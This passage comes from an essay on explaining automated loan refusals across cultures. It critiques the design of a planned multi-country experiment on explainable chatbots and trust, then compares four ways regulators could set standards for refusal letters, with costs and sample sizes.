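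These measures depend less on rating habits than satisfaction ratings do, but they still depend on translation and schooling. Participants also have nothing at stake, while a real applicant may read the letter more carefully or be too upset to read it.

### A planned experiment on four continents

A planned experiment may soon provide better evidence on explainable AI and trust. According to the Worldwide Universities Network's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026), researchers from universities in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands will give some participants a version of ChatGPT that explains how it reached an answer and how confident it is. Others will use the standard version. Both groups will ask for help with health, education and mental health, such as understanding a medical test result.

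The network's March 2026 description presents all of this as future work. Gugushvili describes the same design in *Meeting Online Threats* but gives no results. The undated slides mention seven researchers and include Indonesia as a partner country, but the project title on the slides covers only Europe, North America and Oceania.

The design should show whether explanations change people's attitudes to a chatbot by different amounts in different regions. The researchers would need about 2,800 participants to detect a difference of 0.3 between any two of the four regions. But the planned outcomes are self-reported trust, understanding, confidence and intention to use AI. These can't show whether people trust the right answers and question the wrong ones, which is the project's stated concern. To test that, the researchers would have to include some answers they know to be wrong. The experiment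 also can't show which kind of explanation works best in each region, because it only compares explanations with no explanations.

### Four ways to write the standard

Regulators could use tests like these. Current laws mostly require explanations to be "clear" or "meaningful" and leave the details to the organisation.

| Policy | Cost to the regulator | Cost to the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
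| One fixed text | Writing, translating and testing it | Very low | It suits some readers and systems badly |
| Fixed facts, with locally tested wording and messenger | Listing the facts and checking the tests | A test in each country, and training for messengers | Banks may test for few complaints instead of understanding |
| The applicant chooses the format | Checking that every format contains the facts | Producing and updating every version | People may choose a format they like but don't understand |
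| A duty to show that affected people understood | Setting questions and a pass mark, and auditing results | Repeated tests with people like its applicants | An average can hide groups who understood little |

A fixed text costs little to produce and makes banks easy to compare. It works best for information that never changes, such as how to ask for a review. It can't explain an individual refusal unless it has blanks for the applicant's figures, and banks with different scoring systems would need different blanks.

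Keeping the facts the same but varying the wording would allow for local differences and still give applicants a chance to find the wrong date. Testing two wordings in one country takes about 350 people. At an assumed €10 per person, testing in ten countries would cost the bank €35,000 before translation and staff time. That is little for an international bank but a lot for a small lender, which might share tested letters through a trade association. Local messengers would cost more, because the bank would have to train and keep paying them.

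A choice of format would help people who prefer a recording or a chart. But three formats in five languages make 15 versions, all of which have to convey the same facts. People who read with difficulty must also be able to use the menu for choosing a format, or those who most need the recording will not find it.

Of these policies, only a duty to show that people understand the explanation concerns the result directly. If 80% of 350 people tested understand the letter, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The bank would need a separate sample of similar size to get an equally precise estimate for recent immigrants. The regulator should write the questions, because a bank that sets its own can make them easy.

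Some regulators already require tests of other documents. EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine packet to reflect consultations with the patients who will use it, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to test communications with customers where appropriate. Neither rule requires a comparison between cultures, and medicine companies can usually test a leaflet in one language and then translate it. Testing a refusal letter that way would not check the translation, the step at which "predicted" became "prophecy".

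A regulator could list the facts that every refused applicant must be able to find out, and let banks choose the wording, the order and who delivers them. Banks would have to test whether people understand the explanation in each language, with a minimum result for each major group of customers. If two letters passed equally well, the bank could send the one people preferred.
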